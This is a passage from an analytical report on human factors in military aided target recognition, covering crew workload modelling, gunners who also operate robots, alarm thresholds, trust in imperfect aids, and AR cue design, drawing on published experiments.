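| listens to a two-word message | 9.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 10.8 |

The additional task is equally demanding in both rows, so all of the difference comes from the conflict. When the total passes a threshold the analyst has set, the simulated soldier copes as real soldiers do, for instance by dropping a task or handing it to someone less busy.

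That threshold is the weakest part of the method. According to Mitchell and Samms, researchers have no agreed value for when workload becomes too high, and the Army's own analysts used 7, 60 and 40 in different projects. A single number was hard to defend because workload differs so much between jobs. A tank driver might peak at 200 and a loader at 60, so a threshold of 40 would mark both as overloaded in the existing tank. In 2009 the analysts began to compare each crew member's workload in a proposed vehicle with the same crew member's workload in the current one, separately for each part of the mission. This is easier to justify, but it takes the current tank as the standard. If its commander already has too much to do, a new design can pass without fixing that.

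Researchers outside the Army still use the scales. *Comprehensive Modeling and Evaluation of Workload in Driving Simulation* links them to pupil size, which provides a moment-by-moment measure to compare with the calculated workload.

### The gunner who also controls a robot

In the early 2000s the Army planned a family of lighter armoured vehicles called Future Combat Systems. Its tank would have had a commander, a gunner and a driver. Each platoon would also have had a ground robot, but no dedicated operator for it. In 2005 Mitchell used IMPRINT to find out which of the three crew members could also operate the robot, with 40 as the threshold for overload.

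As Chen and Terrence (2008) summarise the result in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, the gunner was overloaded least often and so seemed the best candidate. But the simulated gunner was consistently overloaded when driving the robot by remote control, and in some runs stopped finding and engaging targets to deal with the robot, which could get the crew killed.

Jessie Chen of the Army Research Laboratory and Carla Joyner then tested the combined job on people. According to Joyner's thesis, 20 university students sat at two screens, one showing the view from a moving tank and the other the robot's controls and video. They trained for about two hours on one day and took the test on another. In each 15-minute run they looked for 20 targets around the tank, ten hostile and ten neutral, and shot at the hostile ones. To imitate talk among the crew, a synthetic voice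 asked them a question roughly every 33 seconds, such as where the enemy was in relation to the robot.

Everyone did the gunnery task by itself and with each of three robot tasks: watching video from a robot that needed no help, supervising a robot that drove itself and sent back pictures to check, or driving the robot with a joystick. No aid pointed out targets around the tank.

| Joyner: averages | Gunnery alone | Watching robot video | Supervising robot | Driving robot |
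|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found around the tank, of 20 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Spoken questions answered correctly | 92% | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| NASA-TLX workload, with gunnery alone set at 100 | 100 | 130 | 159 | 192 |

Driving the robot cut the number of targets found around the tank by 31 per cent and nearly doubled the rated workload. Just watching the video seemed to interfere slightly too, though the difference in targets found could be due to chance. People supervising the robot found 80 per cent of its targets when they had nothing else to do, but 68 per cent when they were also the gunner.

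This is consistent with the problem the model predicted for remote driving. Nobody tested the commander's or the driver's job, though, so it doesn't confirm that the gunner was the right person to choose. The participants were students, and an experienced gunner's performance might drop less. But the screens were side by side, only about six degrees apart. Joyner cites research in which people responded more slowly to events once displays were more than about 6.4 to 7.5 degrees apart, so performance could be worse in a cramped vehicle with awkwardly placed screens.

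The self-driving robot reduced gunnery performance almost as much as the robot steered by joystick. Operators also spotted only 35 per cent of the targets along its route, against 52 per cent when they did the driving, presumably because driving forced them to look at the video. A designer who enters zero seconds of operator time for a self-driving vehicle will therefore underestimate the workload.

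Averages also hide large differences between people. Students who did well on a test of spatial orientation found an average of 10.4 targets around the tank while driving the robot, and the others found 8.1. If any soldier in the unit may have to do the job, the estimate should use the slower operators' times.

### Are 1,500 targets a day too many for people?

The same arithmetic helps with claims about whole headquarters. In February 2026, Col. Jeffrey Pickler, who commands the Army's Second Multidomain Task Force in Europe, told reporters that the Army expected to need to process more than 1,500 targets a day in a large war in Europe. He called this "beyond the human scope" and said the answer was AI and automation. Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) presents the number as a picture of a future war. The Army's transcript of the call,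 Wright's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (2026), shows that it is also a goal. Asked where the number came from, Brig. Gen. Steven Carpenter said the Army was setting such goals to dominate an enemy rather than match one.

Whether Pickler is right depends on how long a person needs per target, which neither officer gave. If a person needs two minutes to check each real target, the checking takes 50 person-hours a day. If the software also produces four false cues for every real target, and a person can reject each in 30 seconds, those 6,000 false cues take another 50 person-hours, for a total of 100.

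| Assumed work | Person-hours a day | People busy at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 targets at 2 minutes each | 50 | 2.1 |
| The same, plus 4 false cues per target at 30 seconds each | 100 | 4.2 |
| The same, but with 9 false cues per target | 163 | 6.8 |
| 1,500 targets at 1 hour each, plus 4 false cues per target | 1,550 | 65 |

To keep utilisation at or below two-thirds in the second case, a headquarters would need seven people on duty, or 21 over three eight-hour shifts. That many people could comfortably handle the work if cues arrived evenly, but an even flow is unlikely. If half of the day's work arrived in four hours, it would keep 12 to 13 people continuously busy during that time.

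The nine false cues in the third row come from a loose comparison. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods, wants a system that reduces 10,000 potential targets to 1,000 priority engagements. Many of the other 9,000 might be real but less important targets, so the nine-to-one ratio isn't a false-cue rate, but a person or a system would still have to sort them.

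Pickler's claim looks much stronger in the last row. He was talking about finding, developing, attacking and assessing targets, and a quick look at a picture is a small part of that. Staff may also have to fix an exact position, check for civilians, choose a weapon and find out afterwards whether the attack worked. *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the NATO air-power centre JAPCC, argues that the alliance lacks the capacity to attack even hundreds of targets a day, and that digital systems and AI could raise capacity more than tenfold without more targeting staff. Judging that forecast would require knowing how long each step takes now and which steps the software would shorten.

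Pickler said that people still check the work at several steps, and that the aim is for the software to agree with a room of analysts on 90 to 95 per cent of targets. If the software met that aim at 1,500 targets a day, the analysts would disagree with it on 75 to 150 of them, and someone would need time to find those among the rest.

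## Choosing between false alarms and missed targets

The aid's threshold determines how many false cues reach a gunner or a headquarters and how many targets they have to find without its help. A designer can calculate a good setting by assuming that people judge each cue on its merits. But after enough false alarms or misses, people start to use the aid differently, so the calculation is only a starting point.

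### What the threshold trades

Signal detection theory describes the aid as well as the tired observer. The aid's sensitivity, *d′*, depends on the sensor, the algorithm and the conditions, not on the threshold. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold produces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. Changing the threshold moves the aid along this curve. A better sensor or algorithm raises the curve, giving more hits at the same false-alarm rate.

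De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, varied this trade-off in a helicopter simulator. Twelve Apache aviators used simulated aids to search for vehicles. One aid used only an infrared camera, and the other added radar, which made it more sensitive. Each aid had a high and a low threshold setting.

| Simulated aid | Chance of marking each target | False alarms per scan |
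|---|---|---|
| Infrared and radar, high threshold | 60% | 0.6 |
| Infrared and radar, low threshold | 90% | 4.5 |
| Infrared alone, high threshold | 60% | 3.6 |
| Infrared alone, low threshold | 90% | 19.8 |

Raising the detection rate from 60 to 90 per cent of targets multiplied the number of false alarms by five to eight. Adding radar at the low threshold removed more than three-quarters of these false alarms.

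Targets can be much rarer than the one object in 50 in the armoured vehicle example. Suppose an aid inspects 10,000 objects in an hour, ten of which are targets, and marks 95 per cent of the targets and only 1 per cent of everything else. On average it marks 9.5 targets and about 100 other objects, so its precision is about 9 per cent. In general, with base rate *p*, hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*,

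precision = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

The table shows the same aid at three thresholds, assuming that the scores of targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width. The last column assumes that the gunner needs 15 seconds for each cue.

| Threshold | Targets marked, of 10 | False alarms | Precision | Reliability | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8.0 | 9 | 48% | 99.9% | 4 minutes |
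| Middle | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 99.0% | 27 minutes |
| Low | 9.9 | 500 | 2% | 95.0% | 127 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 61 false alarms for each additional target found. Lowering it from middle to low adds about 1,000 for each. Somebody therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept for one more target.

### The best threshold on paper

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) write in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that the best threshold depends on how likely a target is, how harmful errors are and how valuable correct answers are. The standard formula follows from comparing the expected loss from giving a cue with the expected loss from not giving one.

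Let *q* be the probability that a particular object is a target, given its score. Let *C*ₘ be how much worse a miss is than a hit, and *C*ₓ how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection. Staying silent costs *qC*ₘ on average, and issuing a cue costs (1 − *q*)*C*ₓ. The aid should therefore issue a cue when

*q* / (1 − *q*) > *C*ₓ / *C*ₘ.

The odds on the left equal the odds before the aid looked, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio *L*, which is how many times more often targets produce that score than non-targets do. The aid should then issue a cue when

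*L* > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*C*ₓ / *C*ₘ].

The best threshold rises as targets become rarer and falls as misses become more serious relative to false alarms. With one target in 1,000 objects, there are 999 non-targets for each target, so the first bracket is 999. The middle threshold in the table corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, so it is the best choice if a miss is about 258 times as bad as a false alarm. If the only harm from a false alarm is the loss of 15 seconds of the gunner's time, choosing that threshold means treating a missed target as equivalent to losing a little over an hour of it.

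The low threshold produces more than two hours of checking in every hour, which is more than an operator can do, even though finding a tank that could kill the crew is surely worth more than an hour of looking. The formula assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful, but when an operator is busy, each additional cue also delays all the others. A false alarm is also far more harmful than the loss of 15 seconds if a hurried crew shoots at it.

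The base rate may also change during a mission. If the crew moves to a sector where targets are a tenth as common, the best likelihood-ratio threshold for a cue rises about tenfold, even though the aid and the consequences of an error are the same.

### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to alarms, distinguished between complying with an aid and relying on it. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert. A gunner who turns the turret when a box appears is complying, while one who watches the robot's video because no box has appeared is relying on the aid.

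Meyer's theory predicts that false alarms should weaken compliance, so that people respond to cues slowly or ignore them (the cry-wolf effect). Misses should weaken reliance, so that people keep searching the scene themselves and neglect their other tasks. When precision is 9 per cent, only about one box in eleven marks a real target, and a gunner busy with something urgent may be right to let a box wait. The same delay is dangerous when the target is real.

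Eye-tracking partly supports the prediction. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had people fly a simulated drone, search the ground and use an aid to watch for system failures. An aid that often missed failures drew their eyes away from the ground search. An aid that often raised false alarms made them slower to look at the failure display after an alert. But Dixon and colleagues point out that false alarms also led people to look at the failure display more at the expense of their other tasks, which Meyer's theory predicts only for misses.

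The researchers therefore designed a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while they watched a gauge. The gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds, and the students had to do some mental arithmetic to tell whether the needle was outside it. The 80 test trials included 40 failures. One group had no aid, a second had a perfect aid, a third had an aid that announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had an aid that announced only eight failures but gave no false alarms. Both imperfect aids were 60 per cent reliable, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

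| Dixon and colleagues | No aid | Perfect aid | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Agreed with correct alerts | not applicable | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with false alarms | not applicable | not applicable | 35% | not applicable |
| Agreed with correct silences | not applicable | 93% | 92% | 82% |

Students whose aid gave many false alarms were worse at spotting failures than students with no aid, and worse than those whose aid missed many failures. They also tracked the ball less well than students with the perfect aid, even in trials where their own aid stayed silent. Their aid never missed a failure, so they had no need to check the gauge in those trials. In their 2007 paper in *Human Factors*, the researchers conclude that false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only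 reliance.

The evidence for damaged reliance comes from the tracking task. When the aid was silent, students whose aid gave many false alarms agreed with it about as often as those with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues attribute the worse tracking to a general loss of trust. The students may also have read the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alert quickly, which would be reasonable with an aid that was wrong in 32 of its 72 alerts. Tracking error was larger with many false alarms than with many misses (243 against 182), but with about eight people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

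Other experiments found less harm from false alarms. *On the relation between reliance and compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found that compliance was relatively stable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), a study of cockpit traffic alerts, found that a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on the pilots' other task. A designer can reasonably expect misses to pull attention from other work and false alarms to slow the response to cues. False alarms may harm other work too, but the evidence doesn't show that they are always the worse error.

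### Two aids with the same reliability in a simulated tank

Chen and Terrence studied this question for gunners who also control a robot. Twenty-four students worked in a simulator similar to Joyner's, with the same kind of spoken questions and one run for each of the same three robot tasks. In each run they had to shoot at ten hostile soldiers around the moving tank and report ten civilians aloud.

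A simulated aid indicated the direction of hostile soldiers with a mark on the screen and a vibration on a belt. It never cued civilians. Twelve students had an aid that gave ten hits, eight false alarms and two correct rejections. The other twelve had one that gave two hits, eight misses and ten correct rejections. Each aid was right in 12 of 20 events. The students knew the cues were unreliable.

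| Average correct | Aid's usual error | Watching robot video | Supervising robot | Driving robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile soldiers found | False alarms | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| | Misses | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Civilians found | False alarms | 33% | 44% | 32% |
| | Misses | 58% | 47% | 41% |
| Robot's targets found | False alarms | 91% | 64% | 77% |
| | Misses | 91% | 74% | 64% |
| Spoken questions | False alarms | 80% | 77% | 78% |
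| | Misses | 87% | 81% | 81% |

Students using the first aid could have found all ten soldiers by following every cue, but on average they found about two-thirds. The second aid cued only two soldiers in each run, so its users found most of their soldiers without a cue.

The first aid seems better for finding soldiers and the second for finding civilians, but *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a later account of the experiment, reports that neither overall difference was statistically significant. The first aid was significantly better for soldiers when the researchers combined some of these data with those from a companion experiment on a perfectly reliable aid, so the result depends on the choice of analysis.

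Joyner's students, who had no aid, found 61, 50 and 47 per cent of all the people around the tank in the same three robot tasks. Counting soldiers and civilians together, the figures here are 55, 50 and 48 per cent with the aid that gave false alarms, and 60, 50 and 46 per cent with the aid that missed targets. This rough comparison between different groups of students suggests that cues from the aid that gave false alarms mainly changed which people the gunner found and hardly increased the number found.

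### Does the better aid depend on the person?

The experiment's most striking claim is about individual differences. Before the test, students filled in a 21-item questionnaire about how well they could focus and switch their attention. The researchers split them at the median into low and high groups for self-rated attentional control. The table gives the average share of hostile soldiers found over the three runs, calculated from the published group averages.

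| Self-rated attentional control | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 73% (5 people) | 50% (7 people) |
| High | 60% (7 people) | 62% (5 people) |

Chen and Terrence report that false alarms did more harm to people with high attentional control, while misses did more harm to those with low control. They suggest that people who struggle to do several tasks at once rely on whatever help they get. With an aid that gives false alarms, they follow its cues and so find most of the soldiers. With an aid that misses targets, they are too ready to assume that no cue means no target. As the robot task grew harder, people with low control who used the aid that missed targets found 60, then 49, then 40 per cent of the soldiers, while those with high control stayed close to 62 per cent.

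The result for people with low control may well be real, but when the targets were hostile soldiers, the opposite result for people with high control was a difference of only two percentage points. The 2008 report says that this group did better with the aid that missed targets, whereas the later account says they did about equally well with either aid.

The way the researchers grouped people may explain the change. They also divided the students by spatial ability, which produced eight groups, two of them with only one person. When each group counts equally, people with high control found 53 per cent of the soldiers with false alarms and 70 per cent with misses, which looks like a clear reversal. The figures are 60 and 62 per cent when each person counts equally, so much of the gap comes from one student who did unusually well.

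The robot task showed the same crossing pattern, and there it was statistically significant. The researchers also report a significant result for civilians, but the published statistic is 3.6, below the threshold of about 4.5. Splitting people at the median is another problem, because it treats two people just either side of the middle as different types and ignores the much larger differences within each half. The questionnaire measures how well people believe they control their attention, which may differ from how well they do.

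An army shouldn't use this questionnaire to choose gunners or thresholds. But the experiment gives a good reason to look at individual results when soldiers try out a threshold, since an average could hide a few people who stop searching whenever the aid gives no cue.

### The 70 per cent rule

Both of these aids were less reliable than a widely quoted limit. In 2005, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments to find the reliability below which people performed worse with an imperfect aid than with none. Chen and Terrence quote that limit as 0.70.

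The figure is an average across different tasks, and individual experiments differ greatly from it. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, an aid that was 85 per cent reliable lowered people's accuracy from 88.3 to 86.3 per cent. People were already slightly more accurate than the aid when they worked without it. With the aid, their sensitivity hardly changed, but they became more willing to report a weapon, as one would expect with an aid that gave eight false alarms for every miss.

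*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes a 1990 experiment in which people were better at identifying ships in infrared images when they had an aid, even one that was only 50 per cent accurate. That accuracy is well above chance, because there were seven classes of ship and guessing would have been right about one time in seven. In a follow-up, only the aids with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy gave a statistically reliable improvement.

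A designer should therefore compare the aid with what the crew can do without it in the same task. Even a good aid may add less than its accuracy suggests. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid whose *d′* was 3, equivalent to being right about 93 per cent of the time when half the cases are targets and both errors are equally likely. Participants combined its advice with their own judgement so inefficiently that they did little better than the least efficient models predicted. Pairs of people collaborated much more efficiently.

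### Why one reliability figure is not enough

In the example with 10,000 objects, the high threshold has the best reliability, at 99.89 per cent. An aid that never issued a cue would score higher, at 99.90 per cent, because 9,990 of the objects are harmless. A buyer who asked only for high reliability could therefore get an aid that finds no targets.

In the tank experiment, the reliability figure also depended on how the researchers counted stretches where the aid correctly gave no cue. The aid that gave false alarms was 60 per cent reliable because they counted two such correct rejections. If they had divided the same drive into more empty stretches and counted each one without a cue as correct, they could have reported 90 per cent with the same cues.

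False alarms per image or per hour are more informative to an operator. See and colleagues review a 1986 test in which people designated targets correctly 67 per cent of the time without cues. They did no better with an aid that gave three false alarms per image, but reached 90 per cent when it gave one and 93 per cent when it gave none. In a 1980 test, people also improved with an aid that gave one false alarm per image. They found more than four distracting, but were uneasy when there were very few. These limits come from tests of particular images and old aids, so they are a poor basis for a general standard.

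Averages can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In their own experiment, See and colleagues asked 12 people to find a Scud missile launcher in radar images. Overall, people found it 79 per cent of the time with or without cues. With cues, they found it 88 per cent of the time when three of the four boxes marked vehicles, including the launcher, and 71 per cent when all four boxes were false. The researchers compared the 71 per cent with the average for all the images without cues. The images in which the algorithm missed the launcher may have been harder for people too, so the false boxes may not explain the whole drop.

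A useful specification would give the hit rate and the false alarms per hour at several thresholds, along with the terrain, weather and base rate of the test. A buyer could then work out the precision for a different base rate and see how changing the threshold would affect missed targets and false alarms.

### When to accept more false alarms

A low threshold makes sense when a miss could be fatal, a check is quick and harmless, and the crew is too busy to search unaided. De Maio and Becker's results come from such favourable conditions, with stationary vehicles and clear infrared images. The aviators found over 98 per cent of the targets overall. The aids cut the helicopter's exposure time from 258 seconds to between 37 and 61, with no difference between thresholds. With the low threshold, there were fewer targets that the aviators never saw on their screens.

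The false marks on objects that looked nothing like vehicles didn't mislead the aviators, who rejected false marks quickly. This partly supports Joseph Welch's argument that false targets do little harm. But the low threshold produced so many marks that the whole list still took longer to complete. De Maio and Becker declined to recommend a threshold because a clumsy display accounted for much of the delay.

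A higher threshold is better when each check takes a long time, such as when a headquarters has to fix a target's position and look for civilians. It may also be better when a crew has no time to check, because a false alarm can then lead directly to an attack on the wrong object. The threshold is hard to set for an anti-drone gun because a missed drone can kill the crew, a false alarm can lead them to shoot down a friendly drone, and they have only seconds to tell the difference.

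The operator's capacity limits how many cues the aid should produce. If each check takes 15 seconds and checks may fill two-thirds of the hour, the gunner can handle 160 cues an hour. For the aid in the example, a threshold that produces 160 cues would catch about 96 per cent of the targets. If radio calls and other duties reduce the gunner's capacity to 109 cues, a threshold set for that number would still catch 95 per cent. Cutting the cues by a third therefore misses very few extra targets here, though it would miss more with a less sensitive aid.

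A second stage can improve this trade-off. Suppose the aid uses the low threshold and sends its 9.9 targets and 500 false alarms to another sensor instead of to the gunner. If the second look passes 96 per cent of those targets and 2 per cent of the false alarms, the gunner receives about 9.5 targets and 10 false alarms. Compared with the middle threshold, precision rises from 9 to 49 per cent with no loss of targets. This works only if the second look provides new evidence, because another algorithm examining the same blurred image may repeat the same mistakes. See and colleagues describe a similar plan for the F-15E, in which radar would find likely targets and an infrared camera would then search those locations. The second look also takes time, which a crew facing an attack drone may not have.

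Another option is for the aid to rank its cues, placing doubtful objects lower on a list instead of interrupting the gunner for each one. It can also display a confidence level. De Maio and Becker's aids showed up to 18 small pictures, six at a time, with the strongest detections first. Aviators worked through these much faster than through the full camera frames, where they had to look for further marks. But the simulated ranking reflected how detectable an object was, and a cow was as detectable as a tank. The experiment therefore shows that a compact list is quick to use, but not how much a good ranking would add.

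A ranked list still needs a threshold, because a busy operator will stop partway down and miss any target below that point, even though the aid detected it. A trial should record how far down the list operators get in their busiest periods, and how many real targets lie below that point.

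## Designing the cue on the screen

The form of a cue affects how quickly the gunner finds the object, how carefully they check it and what else they notice meanwhile. Two displays that use the same algorithm and threshold can therefore lead a crew to make different mistakes. Most aids draw a bright box, but a designer has at least four alternatives.

| Cue | What the operator learns from it | What the operator still has to do |
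|---|---|---|
| Box | Exactly where the object is, once it is in view | Judge the object inside the box |
| Soft highlight (a glow with blurred edges) | The same, from a less abrupt mark | Judge the object inside the glow |
| Arrow | Which way to turn, even for an object out of view | Turn, then judge the object |
| Minimap (a small plan of the area from above) | Where the object is on the plan | Match the plan to the view ahead, then judge the object |
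| Picture of the target | What the target looks like, but not where it is | Search the scene and compare objects with the picture |

### Where the cue appears

A world-fixed cue stays on the object, or keeps pointing at it, as the operator's head or the sensor turns. A display-fixed cue stays in one part of the screen. An arrow of this kind might sit near the bottom of the view and change only its angle.

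World-fixed cues are usually easier to follow but harder to build. For a headset, the software has to know which way the soldier's head is pointing at every moment, a point that a book from the National Academies Press makes about helmet displays. The book also explains that these displays are appealing because their optics make the symbols appear far away, so the soldier doesn't have to refocus. Refocusing between a nearby display and the distance can take up to two seconds, while a glance takes about a quarter of a second. With a tablet, the soldier has to look down, refocus, look up and find the place again.

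A headset can show images in only part of the wearer's view. Microsoft's HoloLens 2 covers 43 degrees from side to side, whereas people normally see about 200. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) describes simulated air combat in which some people wore an opaque 60-degree headset and others sat in a dome with the scene projected around them. Those with the headset found the enemy aircraft more slowly and less accurately. A see-through headset should do less harm because the wearer can still see past its edges, but it adds clutter by laying its marks over whatever the soldier is looking at.

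### How much time a cue saves

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, compared three of these cues in a real room. They analysed the results of 24 people who wore a HoloLens 2 and sat facing a half-circle of 32 objects made of coloured plastic blocks. In each trial they had to find one particular object, and the cue was always right. The search took an average of 10.2 seconds without a cue, 9.2 with a picture, 6.7 with a minimap and 4.9 with a world-fixed arrow. The arrow also cut errors from 19 to 7 per cent, but the other cues did not reliably reduce them.

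A simple model helps to explain the times. Suppose there are *n* objects, and a person needs *T* seconds to look at one and rule it out. On average they find the target about halfway through, and then need *a* seconds to confirm it and respond. An arrow leaves them only one object to inspect:

search time without a cue = *a* + *nT*/2

search time with an arrow = *a* + *T*

From this experiment, the researchers calculated that *T* was about 0.33 seconds and *a* about 4.6. With these values, the model gives 9.9 seconds without a cue and 4.9 with an arrow. These figures match the measured times because the researchers derived *T* and *a* from them, so the match doesn't test the model. The model also doesn't account for the way people skip objects that are obviously the wrong colour or size.

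It is still useful for deciding what to improve. The arrow saves (*n*/2 − 1)*T* seconds, which is five seconds with 32 objects but only half a second with five, so a cue that shows where to look helps most in a crowded scene. With an arrow, the operator spends nearly all of the remaining 4.9 seconds confirming the target and responding. A brighter arrow would hardly reduce that time, but a sharper image or simpler controls might.

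The same model explains why the other cues were slower. With a minimap, people must also work out where a point on the map lies in the view ahead, which took nearly two seconds here. With a picture, they still have to search, but can skip objects that clearly don't match.

The researchers also moved the cues from the centre of the display to about 15 degrees below it. People took 7.3 seconds with the lower position and 6.5 with the central one, but the difference was clear only for the picture. The minimap, the most cluttered of the three, seemed to work slightly better lower down, though that could be chance. In a later experiment with a smaller minimap, moving the cues about 13 degrees down made no overall difference. Designers can therefore put a small arrow in the centre and a detailed map lower down without slowing people much. However, these experiments showed one cue at a time, and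 a battlefield display may show dozens. NUILab's *AR visual search and cognitive load* describes Navy-funded work on the number and placement of cues, but gives no results yet.

### When the arrow points at the wrong object

An operator who follows an arrow has less reason to examine the rest of the scene, which is a problem if the arrow is wrong. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* with 56 psychology students and 48 objects. For half the students, the cue was always right. For the rest, it was wrong in two of every 12 trials (17 per cent), and the instructions warned them that it might be.

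In each trial the students studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched for it without a cue, or with an arrow, a minimap or a picture of the target that stayed in view. When the cue was wrong, the target was not in the room, and the cue indicated a similar object that differed in, for example, colour and shape. The correct response was to select a blue block that meant "not present". In a comparable military error, an aid would mark a farmer's white pickup while the crew was looking for an insurgent's white pickup that had already left.

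| Warden and colleagues (2023): correct responses | Cue right | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

Students without a cue were right 65 per cent of the time. The minimap gave almost the same results as the arrow when the cue was wrong. The arrow was the best cue when it was right, but much worse than the picture when it was wrong.

The paper gives both 43 and 57 per cent as the share of wrong-cue trials in which students with the picture correctly chose the blue block. The 43 is more likely to be correct, because the paper elsewhere gives an error rate of about 60 per cent for the picture. It also reports that students overrode 23 per cent of wrong cues across the three types. If accuracy with the minimap was 13 per cent, the same as with the arrow, the average across the three types would be 23 per cent using the 43 and 28 per cent using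 the 57.

Warden and colleagues attribute the difference partly to memory. Students with the picture could compare it directly with the object, whereas students with the arrow had to remember what the target looked like. Students also took about 15 seconds longer with the picture than with the arrow, and longer even than with no cue. One compromise would be an arrow that leads to the object, followed by a reference picture next to the object during the check, but the experiment did not test that combination.

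Students who rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 11. The students who rejected it presumably searched the rest of the room before deciding that the target was missing. The gunner facing an attack drone has about 17 seconds, which is too short for such a search.

The results may exaggerate the danger for familiar targets, because a trained gunner already knows what a tank looks like and does not have to memorise an arrangement of plastic blocks. The experiment is more relevant to finding one particular vehicle among many similar ones. The 13 per cent is also only about seven correct responses in 56, since each of the 28 students saw just two wrong arrows. On the other hand, the researchers spaced the objects widely so that a small pointing error could not put the arrow on the wrong one. In a crowded street, such an error could make the arrow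 misleading even when the detection was correct.

### How often the arrow has to be right

These accuracies allow a rough estimate of when each cue is worth using. Let *r* be the share of cues that are right. The expected percentage of correct responses is then

arrow: 89*r* + 13(1 − *r*) = 13 + 76*r*

picture: 80*r* + 43(1 − *r*) = 43 + 37*r*

The arrow and the picture give the same number of correct responses when *r* is 30/39, or about 77 per cent. The arrow gives more above that value, and the picture gives more below it. The arrow beats the 65 per cent that people achieved without a cue only when *r* is above about 68 per cent, which happens to be close to the 70 per cent rule for imperfect aids. The picture beats that score when *r* is above about 59 per cent.

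The estimates depend on the disputed numbers. If the picture's accuracy with a wrong cue was 57 per cent, the arrow outperforms the picture only once the arrow is right 83 per cent of the time, which was the reliability in the experiment. In one place, the paper also puts the error rate without a cue at roughly 30 per cent. If that figure is correct, the arrow would have to be right 75 per cent of the time to be better than no cue.

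A designer also has to use the aid's precision, the share of its cues that mark a real target, in the formulas. In the experiment, the aid's reliability was the same as its precision because every aided trial had a cue. In the armoured vehicle example, the aid was 95 per cent reliable, but only 27 per cent of its boxes marked a real target, which is far below every one of these limits. In The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, Gen. John Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, said that aided target recognition could identify pictures of threats up to 98 per cent of the time. That figure can't be used in the formulas either, because it leaves out how often the aid marks harmless objects.

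The calculation assumes that people check a cue equally carefully however often it is wrong. They probably don't, and an operator who sees mostly false boxes will learn to distrust them. The figures of 68 and 77 per cent are therefore useful mainly as a warning about aids whose cues are usually right, because those aids give an operator little practice in rejecting a cue. The calculation also counts all errors as equally harmful and leaves out the 15 seconds that the arrow saves over the picture.

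### Attentional tunnelling

A correct cue can still do harm. If a box marks a tank by the tree line, the gunner may concentrate on the tank and fail to see a man with a rocket launcher in the ditch beside it. This is attentional tunnelling, in which one cue or display holds the operator's attention at the expense of everything else. The usual scores for hits and false alarms would not reveal the problem, because the aid has marked a real target and the gunner has identified it correctly.

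Yeh and colleagues looked for tunnelling with eight civilians and eight Army personnel, six who worked in officer training and two in the National Guard. Participants sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on its walls and wore glasses that imitated a head-worn display. They had to find tanks, soldiers and land mines, report the direction of each and identify the tanks and soldiers as friendly or hostile. They also had to watch a bar on the display and press a button whenever it passed a mark.

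An arrow pointed to every tank and to half of the mines, but never to a soldier. When a cued target came into view, the arrow turned into a reticle, like the mark in a gun sight. One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The aid never cued the device, but the researchers made it stand out more than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority.

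People found mines cued with an arrow much faster than uncued ones, with no loss of accuracy, and the military participants benefited as much as the civilians. But participants found the nuclear device, the most important target, 72 per cent of the time when it was near an uncued soldier and only 53 per cent of the time when it was near a cued tank.

This result is hard to interpret because participants could report only one object per trial before the screen went dark. Somebody who reported the cued tank had no further chance to find the device, while somebody looking for an uncued soldier searched for longer and might come across it. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the arrow held participants' attention or their search ended too early. A less conspicuous mark might help with the first problem, but the second calls for a habit of scanning the area around every marked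 target before moving on.

There is weak evidence that world-fixed cues cause less tunnelling than display-fixed ones, even though they are easier to follow. When the device was near a soldier, people found it more often with world-fixed symbols than with display-fixed ones. The same trend appeared near tanks but could be due to chance. A display-fixed reticle showed only that the target was somewhere in view, so people may have had to use more attention to work out where. The world-fixed reticle covered the object, which may have been a drawback. People took slightly longer to tell friend from foe with it, though that difference could also be due to chance.

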